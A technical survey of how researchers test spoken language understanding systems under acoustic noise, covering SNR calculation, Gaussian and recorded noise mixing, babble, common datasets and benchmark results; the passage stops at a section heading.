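# Measuring the noise robustness of spoken language understanding systems

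## What spoken language understanding systems do and how a noise test works

Spoken language understanding (SLU) converts a spoken request into a structured record of what the speaker wants. Voice assistants in phones, homes and cars rely on it. A system that does well on clear recordings may fail when a fan is running or other people are talking. Researchers measure this weakness by adding noise to test recordings and seeing how far the scores fall. In *NADI 2026*, a report on a competition in Arabic speech processing, Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026) explain that such tests are useful in practice because most benchmarks consist of clean recordings, while systems in use receive degraded audio.

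*SLURP* (Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced a large set of recorded requests to a home assistant, gives the example "Make a calendar entry for brunch on Saturday morning with Aaronson". The intent is what the speaker wants done, here creating a calendar entry. The slots are the details the intent needs, each with a value: event = brunch, date = Saturday, time of day = morning, person = Aaronson. These terms vary between datasets. SLURP splits the intent into a scenario (calendar) and an action (create entry), and calls the slots entities.

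The same paper gives a faulty output for this sentence. "Aaronson" appears as "Aron's son", which is a hearing error, and "morning" is the correct word but is filed under date instead of time of day. A noise test scores the finished record, so both kinds of error count, including those a system would make in a silent room.

The format of the record is changing. In *Spoken Function Calling*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2026) have models write a function call instead of an intent and slots. For example, a model might call a "delete reminder" function with the reminder's content and time as arguments. The function name replaces the intent and the arguments replace the slots, so the same kind of noise test applies.

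### Three designs and where noise enters

A cascade works in two steps. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the audio into written words, and a language model or other text program then extracts the intent and slots from those words. The text program never receives the audio, so if noise has destroyed a word in the first step, only the surrounding words can help recover it. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, ran a cascade on commands with other voices in the background, at about a third of the speaker's power. The recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the language model produced a command to deactivate an object called "feet". The recogniser also turned a question about rain on Monday into one about going straight on Monday, which the language model classified under transport.

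Even a good recogniser can make a cascade much less accurate. Peng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on *MAC-SLU*, a set of Chinese in-car commands with synthetic speech. Given the correct text, the model got the whole record right for 61% of requests. This fell to 47% with transcripts in which 3.6% of the characters were wrong, and to 35% when 10.4% were wrong. Some transcription errors do no harm, though. At least one of the two recognisers that Bastianelli and colleagues used transcribed nearly 60% of the SLURP data perfectly. Including requests with a flawed transcript but correct slot values raises the share to about 73%.

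An end-to-end model is a single trained system that goes from audio to meaning. Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues (2019), in *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*, built theirs from three modules. They trained the first two on 960 hours of English speech to recognise phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and then words. They then discarded the parts that output phonemes and words, and trained the third module to turn the remaining internal signals into an intent, so the model never produces a transcript. Other end-to-end models do produce one on the way. Lai, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Spoken Language Understanding via Self-Supervised Speech and Language Model Pretraining*, trained a recogniser and a language model together, and their system outputs words, intent and slots.

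In an end-to-end model without a transcript, noise distorts the internal signals. Lugosch and colleagues describe a weakness that appears even without noise. If the training commands mention only "bedroom" and "washroom", their model takes "bathroom" for "bedroom", because "bathroom" sounds more like "bedroom" than like "washroom". Noise that makes one word sound more like another could switch the intent in the same way, and an engineer would have no misspelt transcript to check.

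A speech LLM is a large language model that takes audio as input. A speech encoder converts the recording into vectors, an adapter fits these to the language model, and the language model writes the intent and slots as text. Noise corrupts the vectors, and the output can then be wrong even when it is fluent and well formed. In the test by Choi and colleagues, the speech LLM identified the right intent in a request for rap music but put "rock" in the genre slot. The cascade had a correct transcript of that recording and got the genre right. Determining which design is more robust overall would require a larger sample.

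### The test sets that recur

Three collections of English requests are common in noise tests. The counts below come from Lugosch and colleagues for Fluent Speech Commands, Bastianelli and colleagues for SLURP, and Lai and colleagues for the selection of ATIS they used.

| | ATIS | Fluent Speech Commands | SLURP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | flight requests | smart-home commands | home-assistant requests |
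| Recordings | about 5,200 | 30,043 | 72,277 |
| Hours of audio | 8 | 19 | 58 |
| Speakers | over 600 | 97 | 177 |

ATIS, the Air Travel Information System, dates from 1990. *The ATIS Spoken Language Systems Pilot Corpus*, by Hemphill, Godfrey and Doddington, describes how employees of Texas Instruments planned trips by talking to what looked like a computer system, while two people in another room typed up the speech and looked up the answers. The employees wore a headset microphone and held down a mouse button to speak. A second microphone stood on the desk, and the experimenters put a workstation in the room to reproduce office noise. The employees made up their requests as they spoke, and 18% of the 1,041 utterances contain a stumble. *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task*, by Dahl, Bates and colleagues, describes the later addition of about 12,000 utterances from five sites, with a flight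 database that had grown from 11 cities to 46.

Fluent Speech Commands is a tidier dataset, which Lugosch and colleagues crowdsourced from people who recorded fixed phrases such as "turn up the heat in the kitchen". Other crowd workers checked the clips, and the researchers removed any that were unintelligible or contained the wrong phrase. Every command has three slots (action, object and location), and each combination of values counts as one intent, which makes 31 intents in 248 phrasings. The MAC-SLU paper counts intents differently and lists only six for the same dataset.

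For SLURP, participants read requests from a tablet in conditions typical of a home or office. A microphone array recorded them from a distance, and some also wore a headset. They sat, stood or walked about, and sometimes spoke facing away from the array. SLURP contains 34,603 headset recordings and 37,674 distant ones, and studies differ in which they use. *Multimodal Audio-textual Architecture for Robust Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) uses only the headset recordings, whereas Choi and colleagues tested on the full test portion of 13,078 recordings. The "clean" condition, meaning the recordings as published with nothing added, therefore differs between studies. Lai and colleagues call ATIS and Fluent Speech Commands very clean, but that description does not fit SLURP's distant recordings of people walking about or facing away from the microphones.

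SLURP also has far more varied wording, with 17,181 different sentences compared with 248 in Fluent Speech Commands. All 248 phrasings appear in both the training and test data, and only the speakers are new. A model can therefore succeed by matching each recording to a phrase from its training data. In *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks*, Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues (2021) split Fluent Speech Commands again so that the test phrasings did not appear in training. The accuracy of four versions of the Lugosch model fell from 97–99% to 78–88%.

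In *Semantic Complexity in End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*, McKenna, Choudhary and colleagues (2020) took 1.6 million requests to a commercial voice assistant and progressively removed those with the rarest word sequences. Intent accuracy rose as the remaining requests became less varied. Removing 79% of the requests at random barely changed the accuracy of the model they checked, so the smaller size of the filtered data does not explain the rise.

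Having few possible phrasings also makes commands easier to recognize in noise, since a listener who knows them all can identify one from a fragment. Choi and colleagues tested speech LLMs with background voices as loud as the speaker. On Fluent Speech Commands, the share of commands that the larger model got fully correct fell from 99.3% to 65.8%, a drop of 33.5 points. On SLURP, its intent accuracy alone fell from 86.0% to 33.3%, a drop of 52.7 points, even though this is a more lenient score. The difference in wording is probably only part of the reason for SLURP's larger drop, because many of its recordings were difficult before anyone added noise.

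### Noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

The tests described here cover only acoustic noise, which is unwanted sound in the audio. "Noise" has other meanings in this field. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, study seven kinds of noise in text, including misspellings ("book a flite"), paraphrases and synonyms. *An Effective Spoken Language Understanding Approach Leveraging Query-Adaptive Intent Detection* (2026), which tests on SLURP, uses "transcription noise" to mean a speech recogniser's mistakes.

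Its strength relative to the speech is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ noise power)

The scale is logarithmic. At 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power. At 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 20 dB it has a hundred times the power. Below 0 dB, the noise is stronger. A change of 3 dB roughly doubles or halves the ratio.

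Sound levels in a room are also measured in decibels, so subtracting the noise level from the speech level gives the SNR. Ordinary conversation measures about 60 dB at a distance of one metre. In a quiet bedroom, with background noise of about 30 dB, the SNR is 30 dB. Next to a running dishwasher at about 50 dB, it is 10 dB. In a crowded bar, where the chatter is as loud as the person speaking, it is 0 dB. These figures are approximate. An SNR is normally an average over a whole recording, so at 10 dB a loud vowel may be much louder than the noise while a soft "f" or "s" in the same word is inaudible.

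### From recordings to a table of scores

A noise test starts with recordings whose correct intents and slots are known. The experimenter uses a computer to add noise to each recording but keeps the labels the same, because "turn on the lights" is the same request with or without noise. The system processes both the clean and the noisy recordings, and a scoring program compares its output with the labels. The degradation is the clean score minus the noisy score.

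This method keeps speakers, sentences and labels the same in every run, so the added noise accounts for the difference in scores. Tests on naturally noisy recordings lack that control. *SLURP-TN* (2026), a study of SLU in Tunisian Arabic, gives separate scores for clean, headphone and noisy recordings. Error rates were higher on the noisy recordings, but the results also suggest that the noisy test recordings may be cleaner than the noisy validation recordings.

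Lai and colleagues, for example, mixed everyday background sounds into ATIS at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. For a cascade with an older type of recogniser, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) rose from 13% to 45%. The intent score fell from 94.6 to 88.9 and the slot score from 85.1 to 69.6. Each noisy figure pools all five levels, including 40 dB, where the noise has a ten-thousandth of the power of the speech, so readers can't tell how the system does at 0 dB.

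Many studies therefore give each level its own column. The table below does this with invented figures for two imaginary systems. Intent accuracy is the percentage of requests whose intent the system identifies correctly. Slot F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the system misses slots or adds spurious ones.

| System and score | Oracle transcript | Clean | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
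| A, intent accuracy | 92 | 90 | 87 | 76 | 48 |
| A, slot F1 | 85 | 76 | 71 | 55 | 27 |
| B, intent accuracy | 90 | 86 | 85 | 79 | 58 |
| B, slot F1 | 84 | 71 | 69 | 61 | 36 |

The oracle transcript is the correct human transcript, given to the system in place of audio. System A reaches a slot F1 of 85 with it and 76 on clean recordings, so it loses nine points before any noise is added. At 10 dB, A loses another 14 points of intent accuracy and 21 points of slot F1 relative to its clean scores. Noise often lowers slot F1 more than intent accuracy because a name or a time may depend on a single word, while several words usually indicate the intent.

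Reading down the columns shows that A has higher intent accuracy on clean recordings and at 20 dB, while B does better at 10 dB and 0 dB. Someone choosing between them would need to know how noisy the room will be.

Accuracy also falls faster as the noise gets louder. A loses 11 points of intent accuracy between 20 and 10 dB and 28 between 10 and 0 dB. Real results show the same pattern. For the larger speech LLM on SLURP, Choi and colleagues' figures for background voices imply a loss of 6 points of intent accuracy from 15 to 10 dB, 15 from 10 to 5 dB, and 26 from 5 to 0 dB. A test that stopped at 10 dB would have made that model look fairly robust.

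## Adding Gaussian noise at a set level

Gaussian noise is the easiest disturbance to make. A program draws a random number for every sample of a recording and adds it to that sample. The numbers come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so most are small and a few are large. A listener hears the result as a steady hiss. The only setting is the distribution's standard deviation, sigma (σ), which controls how loud the hiss is. To test at a chosen SNR, the experimenter has to calculate sigma for each recording.

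### Calculating sigma

Digital audio is a list of numbers, usually between −1 and 1. The power of a recording is the average of its squared samples, and the square root of that average is the root mean square (RMS). The power of the noise is σ². Putting both into the definition of the SNR gives:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(RMS² ÷ σ²) = 20 × log₁₀(RMS ÷ σ)

Solving for sigma gives:

σ = RMS ÷ 10^(SNR/20)

If a recording has an RMS of 0.05, the sigma for an SNR of 10 dB is 0.05 divided by the square root of 10 (about 3.16), or about 0.016. For 0 dB the divisor is 1, so sigma is 0.05, the same as the RMS of the speech. The random draw adds very little error. A two-second command at 16,000 samples per second gets 32,000 random numbers, and their power is normally within about 0.1 dB of the target.

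A larger error comes from treating the original recording as pure speech. Many of SLURP's distant recordings already contain room noise. If that noise is 15 dB below the speech and the experimenter adds the same amount of Gaussian noise, the real SNR is about 12 dB. The existing noise makes almost no difference at a nominal 0 dB, so the SNR labels are least accurate in the mildest conditions.

### Using the same sigma for everyone

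Some experimenters skip this calculation and use one sigma for all recordings. With a sigma of 0.01, recordings with RMS levels of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 have SNRs of about 6, 14 and 20 dB. Relative to the speech, the quietest recording has 25 times as much noise power as the loudest, so the test partly measures loudness. If one group of speakers sat further from the microphone, the system would seem to understand that group worse.

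One argument for a fixed noise level is that a real fan doesn't get louder when a loud person speaks. *Moonshine*, a 2024 paper on speech recognition for live transcription and voice commands, reports that fan noise in user studies of a tablet application produced a measured SNR of 9 to 17 dB, depending on the speaker. A fixed sigma would imitate this well if test recordings preserved how loudly people spoke. In a crowdsourced dataset, though, the recording level also reflects each person's microphone and its settings.

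Testing loudness separately is cleaner. *Moonshine* (2024) did this by turning down the volume of the recordings without adding noise. Its model made fewer word errors than OpenAI's Whisper recogniser over most of the range, but more after reductions of over 40 dB, which left less than a hundredth of the original amplitude.

Readers also can't work out the SNR from a fixed sigma unless they know the speech level. *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) used a sigma of 1 and added noise to each sample with a set probability. If that probability is 0.1, the average noise power is 0.1. The SNR would then be 10 dB for speech scaled to an RMS of 1, but −16 dB for speech at an RMS of 0.05, which would be drowned out by the noise.

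Researchers sometimes add Gaussian noise to text features rather than to audio. *Mitigating Multimodal Inconsistency via Cognitive Dual-Pathway Reasoning for Intent Recognition* (2026) reports an intent F1 of 55.65% when noise with a sigma of 0.3 is added to the numerical features that represent the text, and 22.68% at a sigma of 0.7. These figures don't show how well the system would perform on audio with background hiss.

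### Pauses lower the measured speech level

Most recordings of commands include some silence before and after the words. Silence lengthens the clip without adding energy, so it lowers the average power. Suppose half of a clip is silent and its overall RMS is 0.05. The RMS while the person is speaking is then about 0.071, and noise added at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB for the whole clip is 13 dB below the speech. If only a quarter of the clip is speech, the noise is 16 dB below it.

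Two researchers who trim the same recordings differently would therefore add different amounts of noise and both report 10 dB. A few decibels can matter a lot, as Choi and colleagues' SLURP results showed.

The standard remedy is to measure the active speech level, which the International Telecommunication Union defines in Recommendation P.56. The program follows the loudness of the recording over time and counts as active the stretches above a threshold. It also counts the 0.2 seconds after each stretch, to include the brief gaps between syllables. It then divides the total energy by the active time instead of the full length of the clip. The threshold has to lie 15.9 dB below the resulting speech level, so the program tries several thresholds until one meets this condition. The experimenter then calculates sigma from the active level instead of the overall RMS. *Moonshine* describes a simpler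 version, which calculates speech power after removing the quiet sections.

### A flat spectrum

Because each random number is independent of the others, Gaussian noise made this way has equal power at all frequencies. Engineers call such noise white, by analogy with white light. "Gaussian" describes the distribution of the values and "white" the spectrum, but in speech testing both words usually refer to the same noise.

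Unlike white noise, speech has most of its power below about 1,000 Hz, where vowels are strongest, and little above 4,000 Hz. A recording with 16,000 samples per second covers frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, so half of the white noise falls above 4,000 Hz, where speech is weakest. That noise masks high-pitched consonants such as "s" and the burst of a "t", which are already quieter than vowels. The "f" sound is especially vulnerable because it is a faint hiss. In "lights off", white noise can hide the "f" that distinguishes the command from "lights on", but it masks the low hum of the "n" in "on" less.

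Lowering the sampling rate after adding white noise can raise the signal-to-noise ratio, because the noise is spread evenly across frequencies. Converting a noisy recording from 48,000 to 16,000 samples per second removes the two-thirds of the noise that lies above 8,000 Hz, so a nominal 10 dB becomes nearly 15 dB.

Experiments suggest that white noise does more damage than its SNR would lead one to expect. *StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested tokenizers, which turn audio into a sequence of symbols for a language model to read, by comparing their symbols for clean and noisy versions of the same speech. The noise was either white noise at 25 dB or brown noise, a deep rumble, at 16 dB. The white noic had only about an eighth of the power, yet it changed more symbols in 13 of the 15 tokenizer configurations. For the tokenizer of the speech LLM GLM-4-Voice, white noise changed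 42% of the symbols and brown noise changed 30%. A changed symbol doesn't necessarily change the meaning, so these figures measure sensitivity to noise, not mistakes in understanding.

Word errors follow a similar pattern. *SUTA-LM* (Huang, Lin and Lee, 2025) tested an older recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, on audiobook recordings with ten kinds of noise, all at 10 dB. The word error rate was 45.1% with Gaussian noise, 29.5% with a vacuum cleaner and 14.2% with an air conditioner. Only the noise of neighbours was worse, at 81.7%. Using Gaussian noise to stand in for an air conditioner would have greatly overestimated this recogniser's error rate.

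Researchers use white noise because it is easy to generate and requires no noise recordings. Another laboratory can also recreate exactly the same noise from the same random seed. *VocalBench-DF* (2025), a benchmark for speech LLMs, calls white noise one of the most common kinds in real environments and lists electrical current and wind as typical sources. The hiss of a cheap microphone amplifier is close to white noise, but wind is mostly a low rumble. The usual sounds of a home, such as traffic, kitchen appliances and other people, are either stronger at low frequencies or change from moment to moment.

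### White noise against babble

At the same SNR, white noise is not always harder for a system to handle than other voices. In *TELEVAL*, a benchmark for spoken conversation in Chinese, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 11 speech LLMs 300 general-knowledge questions in synthetic speech. They added white noise or babble (a mixture of many voices) from Noise-92, a published noise collection, at six levels from −5 to 20 dB. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted phrase.

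The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. The averages in the last row cover all 11.

| Model | Clean | White, 10 dB | Babble, 10 dB | White, 0 dB | Babble, 0 dB | White, −5 dB | Babble, −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 52.7 | 55.7 | 40.3 | 24.3 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 53.3 | 49.7 | 39.3 | 28.0 |
| Freeze-Omni | 57.7 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
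| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 36.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Average of 11 models | 58.5 | 53.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 | 44.7 | 29.7 | 21.8 |

At 0 dB, white noise did more harm than babble to all 11 models except Baichuan-Omni-1.5. At −5 dB, babble did more harm to 10 of the 11. At 5 dB, seven models did worse with white noise, three did worse with babble, and one had the same score with both. SpeechGPT-2.0-preview was especially sensitive to white noise, losing 14 points with it at 10 dB and none with babble.

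The two spectra may explain the reversal, though the experiment didn't test this. At milder levels, babble leaves many of the weak, high-frequency consonants audible, while white noise already hides them. Babble's power is in the same frequency range as the spoken question, so once it is louder than the speaker, it covers the vowels too, and a model may start to follow the background voices instead of the speaker's.

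Some of the differences are too small to mean much. LLaMA-Omni2's two scores at −5 dB, 16.0 and 15.7, differ by one question, which is worth a third of a point. A few models even did slightly better with white noise at 20 dB than with clean recordings.

### What is known about intents and slots

TELEVAL does not score intents or slots. A model can recognize every word of a question and still be marked wrong because it lacks the information needed to answer. It also gets no partial credit for identifying the topic but missing a name, whereas a separate slot score would show that the error was in the name.

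Results from 2025 and 2026 for intents and slots with Gaussian noise in the audio are hard to find. Choi and colleagues scored both on SLURP, but they used babble made by mixing three to seven speech recordings. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), a study of spoken commands for groups of drones, reports accuracy for each intent in clean and noisy conditions. Noise lowered the accuracy of every intent, but accuracy fell most for short words such as "zoom" and "survey", while "altitude" remained almost perfect. The recogniser often transcribed "zoom" as a similar-sounding word. Overall accuracy at a given noise level therefore depends on which commands are in the test.

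*MMSU* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest Gaussian noise test described as spoken language understanding, but it has no intents or slots either. It contains 5,000 multiple-choice questions about short recordings, covering skills from recognising emotion to interpreting puns. Wang, Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise at half the recording's original amplitude and then at equal amplitude. The SNRs are about 6 and 0 dB if "amplitude" means RMS, but the noise was much stronger if it means the waveform's peak.

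All the models tested in noise lost only a little accuracy. The paper takes this as a sign that the models use the audio instead of guessing from the text of the question. That conclusion is doubtful, because a model that ignored the audio would lose no accuracy. The models' accuracy also had limited room to fall, since random guessing gets about 25% of the questions right and the best model got only 61% without added noise. On the questions that tested perception, no model exceeded 47%.

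### Which levels researchers choose

The studies with Gaussian noise use very different levels. The third column is a calculation from the SNR.

| Study | SNR of the Gaussian noise | Noise power as a share of speech power | What the study scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 25 dB | 0.3% | changed symbols |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 dB | 10% | word errors |
| Wang and colleagues | about 6 and 0 dB, if amplitude means RMS | 25% and 100% | multiple-choice answers |
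| Li and colleagues | −5 to 20 dB | 1% to 316% | spoken question answering |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 dB, the noise has a thousand times the power it has at 25 dB for the same speech. Two papers that report robustness to Gaussian noise may therefore be based on tests under very different conditions.

The choice of noise level depends partly on the purpose of the test. Song and colleagues picked levels that would not affect how people perceive the speech, because they wanted to see whether a harmless change would disrupt the tokenizer. Their result doesn't cover louder conditions, such as a noisy kitchen. The choice also depends on how many experiments are practical to run. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (2025) uses a single level, 5 dB, for all its noisy test sets, on the grounds that this is realistic and keeps the number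 of experiments manageable.

Testing at a single noise level can hide large differences between systems. In TELEVAL, the scores of Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and Freeze-Omni differed by one question on clean recordings. The gap was 5 points with white noise at 20 dB and 22 points at 0 dB.

A score that mixes noise types as well as levels hides even more than the pooled ATIS scores of Lai and colleagues. *VoxEval* (Cui, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gave speech models a spoken knowledge exam and added one of four kinds of noise, chosen at random, to each question. One kind was Gaussian noise, at a random level between 5 and 20 dB. GLM-4-Voice scored 37.6% with clean audio and 37.0% with noise, and a cascade of Whisper and a Llama language model went from 55.3% to 55.5%.

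Another approach is to set the acceptable error and search for the noise level that produces it. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) defines a "critical SNR" as the lowest SNR at which a model keeps the word error rate at or below a chosen limit, such as 10%. The researchers estimate this value separately for each combination of recording, noise and model, because the same SNR can produce very different numbers of errors. Within each combination, they vary only the SNR.

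## Adding recorded background noise

Adding Gaussian noise takes one line of code, but it doesn't sound like a slammed door or a television in the next room. To test with such sounds, researchers mix recordings of them into the speech. The arithmetic is nearly the same, but the task is harder because researchers must also choose which recording to use, which seconds of it, and where to place them in the command.

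### The mixing recipe

The experimenter picks a noise recording and converts it to the sampling rate of the speech. A program then cuts or repeats the recording to match the length of the command, scales it to the target SNR, and adds it to the speech sample by sample.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the scaling in full for *SQuTR*, a set of spoken search queries in English and Chinese. They use the same formula as for Gaussian noise but also divide by the RMS of the noise, because a recording has its own level. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, noise with an RMS of 0.2 and a target of 10 dB, the program would multiply every noise sample by about 0.079. They trim silence from both ends of the query before measuring the RMS.

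The sum of speech and noise can exceed the range from −1 to 1. *SQuTR* scales the whole mixture down, which preserves the SNR because speech and noise shrink by the same factor. Other programs clip each out-of-range sample to the nearest limit. This distorts the loudest moments and adds a second disturbance that the SNR doesn't measure.

The finished mixtures are worth measuring. *Background noise*, a demonstration page for the benchmark OmniAgentBench, reports that the recordings first released had an SNR of only about 8 dB and that the noise masked the speech. A corrected version, set to 15 dB, measured between 14.9 and 16.1 dB. The noise in the first release was about five times as powerful as in the corrected version.

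### Three noise collections

Most researchers take their noise from a public collection. *MUSAN* (Snyder, Chen and Povey, 2015) collects free recordings to train programs that distinguish speech from music and other sounds. *A scalable noisy speech dataset and online subjective test framework* (Reddy, Beyrami and colleagues, 2019) presents Microsoft's MS-SNSD, a dataset built for work on removing noise from calls. *DEMAND* (Thiemann, Ito and Vincent, 2013) contains recordings of everyday places, made with 16 microphones at once.

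| | MUSAN | MS-SNSD | DEMAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of noise | 929 files, about 6 hours | 14 types, 10 recordings of each | 18 places, 5 minutes of each |
| Examples | dial tones, thunder, footsteps | air conditioner, typing, door shutting | kitchen, bus, cafeteria |
| Origin | Free Sound and Sound Bible websites | DEMAND and the Freesound website | in and around Rennes, France |

MUSAN also contains about 60 hours of speech and 42 hours of music, so a paper that uses "MUSAN noise" has to specify whether that means speech, music or other sounds, such as fax machines.

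DEMAND has 16 channels of noise from each of 18 places, but only 90 minutes of distinct sound. The channels for each place record the same five minutes from microphones at most 21.8 cm apart, so a system trained on one channel and tested on another is tested on practically the same noise it was trained on.

MS-SNSD has a different problem, in that some noise types have more files than others, so a program that picks files at random would favour those types. *A Benchmarking on Cloud based Speech-To-Text Services for French Speech*, a 2021 comparison of transcription services, counts 181 noise files in the collection and keeps 96 of them, in 18 types, so that no type is over-represented.

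Everyday noise can cause surprisingly few extra recognition errors. *SQuTR* used noise from 16 of the places recorded in DEMAND, plus babble from another collection. For English queries, the Whisper recogniser's word error rate rose from 3.3% on clean speech to 4.5% at 10 dB and 7.8% at 0 dB. The queries were synthetic speech, which is usually clear and evenly paced, so people talking in a real station would probably be harder to transcribe.

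### Babble from three to seven voices

The usual method for making babble comes from research on recognising speakers by their voices. In *X-VECTORS*, Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2018) summed recordings of three to seven randomly chosen MUSAN speakers and added the result to the speech at 13 to 20 dB to make training data more varied. Babble at these levels is fairly quiet. Choi and colleagues also mixed three to seven voices for their SLURP test but went down to 0 dB, where the babble has 20 times the power it has at 13 dB.

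A range of levels can consist of only a few fixed values. *Make_mfcc.sh failed* (Madar, 2019), a post on the user forum of the speech toolkit Kaldi, shows a command for this kind of babble that allows only four levels (13, 15, 17 and 20 dB).

It can also be unclear whether an SNR applies to each voice or to their sum. *Clova Baseline System for the VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2020* describes adding three to seven recordings at 13 to 20 dB, which could mean either. If each of seven equally strong voices is 13 dB below the speaker, their sum is only about 4.5 dB below. Two laboratories could both report "babble at 13 dB" while one used seven times as much noise power as the other.

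The number of voices matters too. Listeners can often pick out whole words when three people talk at once, but twenty voices merge into a steadier murmur. *Towards noise-robust speech inversion through multi-task learning with speech enhancement*, a 2026 study on estimating mouth movements from speech, used 5 to 20 speakers. For the *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018), researchers played nine MUSAN voices through three loudspeakers in a real room.

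The content of background speech can also matter. The speech toolkit SpeechBrain (2020) has a function that makes babble by mixing recordings from the same batch. In a test of voice commands, the background would then consist of other commands. The system might carry out one of those, and its score would depend on which recordings were batched together.

### Steady and sudden noise

Reddy and colleagues classify noise from air conditioners, vacuum cleaners and copy machines as steady, and noise from announcements and shutting doors as changing. An average SNR describes a vacuum cleaner's noise well because the noise affects every word about equally, but it describes the noise of a slamming door badly.

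Suppose a slam lasts 0.2 seconds in a two-second command and the program sets the SNR to 5 dB over the whole clip. All the noise energy falls within a tenth of the time, so the SNR is about −5 dB during the slam, and the rest of the command is clean. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020), a competition in removing noise from calls, avoids this by measuring the SNR only over segments where both speech and noise are active. With that method, the slam would have a tenth of the power at the same 5 dB setting.

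For SLU, the timing of the slam matters as much as its strength. In "set an alarm for seven please", a slam over "for" probably changes nothing, while one over "seven" can make the system get the time slot wrong even if it still recognizes the intent. If the slot word lasts 0.4 seconds and is in the middle of the two-second clip, a slam at a random moment has a one-in-three chance of overlapping it. The resulting slot F1 averages a few badly damaged commands with many that lost nothing important.

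Noise recordings without speech contain no information on when a noise occurs relative to an utterance, as the *VAANI Noise Event Dataset* (2026) points out about one collection of Indian noise. The experimenter has to choose the timing or leave it to chance. Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues added MUSAN's short noises at one-second intervals, which controls how many there are but not which words they overlap. A more informative test would place the same door slam over the slot word in one run and over a filler word in another, then compare the slot scores.

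Kaldi has separate settings for background and foreground noises. Snyder (2018) explains in *Data augmentation with background noise*, on the toolkit's forum, that background noises repeat until they cover the full recording and can overlap to simulate babble.

### Assigning noise to commands

An example by Reddy and colleagues uses 14 noise types and five SNR levels, which gives each command 70 possible noisy versions. A researcher with 3,000 commands can test all 210,000 versions or give each command one random combination. Random assignment leaves about 43 commands per combination, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Testing every version reduces the margin to under 2 points and makes the comparison fairer, because each noise affects the same sentences and speakers.

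Random levels are more useful in training, where variety is the aim. The study of mouth movements drew a random SNR between 0 and 10 dB for each training recording, but tested at fixed levels of −5, 0, 5 and 10 dB.

Any random choice needs a fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator. Without one, the same command might be mixed with vacuum cleaner noise for one system and light traffic for another. A seed reproduces the same mixtures only with the same noise files in the same order and the same software, so publishing the mixed recordings is safer.

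Researchers also have to keep test noise out of the training data. The mouth-movement study used MUSAN and one set of voices for training, then tested with other voices and with noise from the Deep Noise Suppression Challenge. Reddy and colleagues used similar types of noise in both sets but different recordings. Their test can therefore show how a system handles a new vacuum cleaner, for example, but not how it handles a type of noise that was missing from training.

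Keeping test noise separate from training noise is difficult with pretrained models. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) fine-tuned the Whisper recogniser on 105 hours of sound from the DEMAND, MUSAN and AudioSet collections. Testing that model with DEMAND's kitchen noise would not measure how it handles unfamiliar noise. Collections with different names can also overlap. MS-SNSD includes recordings from DEMAND, and both MS-SNSD and MUSAN took files from Freesound, so a careful check has to compare individual files.

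### Audio2Tool

In *Audio2Tool*, Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues (2026) tested how noise affects spoken tool calls. Their dataset has about 30,000 requests to cars, smart homes and wearable devices. For each request, a system has to choose the right function from 152 and fill in its arguments. Language models wrote the requests, and two speech synthesisers read them aloud in voices cloned from real speakers.

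For the noise test, Pahwa and colleagues took babble, mechanical hum and impulsive noise (short bursts) from MS-SNSD and added each at +15, +5 and −5 dB. The paper shows the scores only in a plot, and its text states that performance deteriorated significantly.

In the main results, the speech LLM Qwen3-Omni chose the right function for 85% of requests with a parameter, such as "Set the temperature to 72", but got the whole call right for only 16%. A text model with 8 billion parameters, given the correct transcript, scored 77% and 10%, so most of the errors in the arguments were not caused by mishearing. Because so few calls were fully correct to begin with, the choice of function is the better measure of how much noise hurts performance.

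The baseline is also uncertain because the recordings behind these scores may already contain noise. The procedure for building the dataset mixes car and room noise into the synthetic speech.

One category of requests tests whether the system obeys only the driver when a second voice gives a different command, which ordinary babble does not test. For example, the driver says "Navigate home" while the second voice says "Set temperature to 72". The best system, a cascade of Whisper and a Gemma language model, chose the right function in 50.5% of these cases, compared with 41.7% for Qwen3-Omni.

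*BFCL Audio*, a similar benchmark with about 6,200 tasks, measures the effect of noise. Every system did noticeably worse with noise, and even the best one dropped by about 10%. For example, an assistant asked to book a flight to Austin might book one to Boston.

### RSA-Bench

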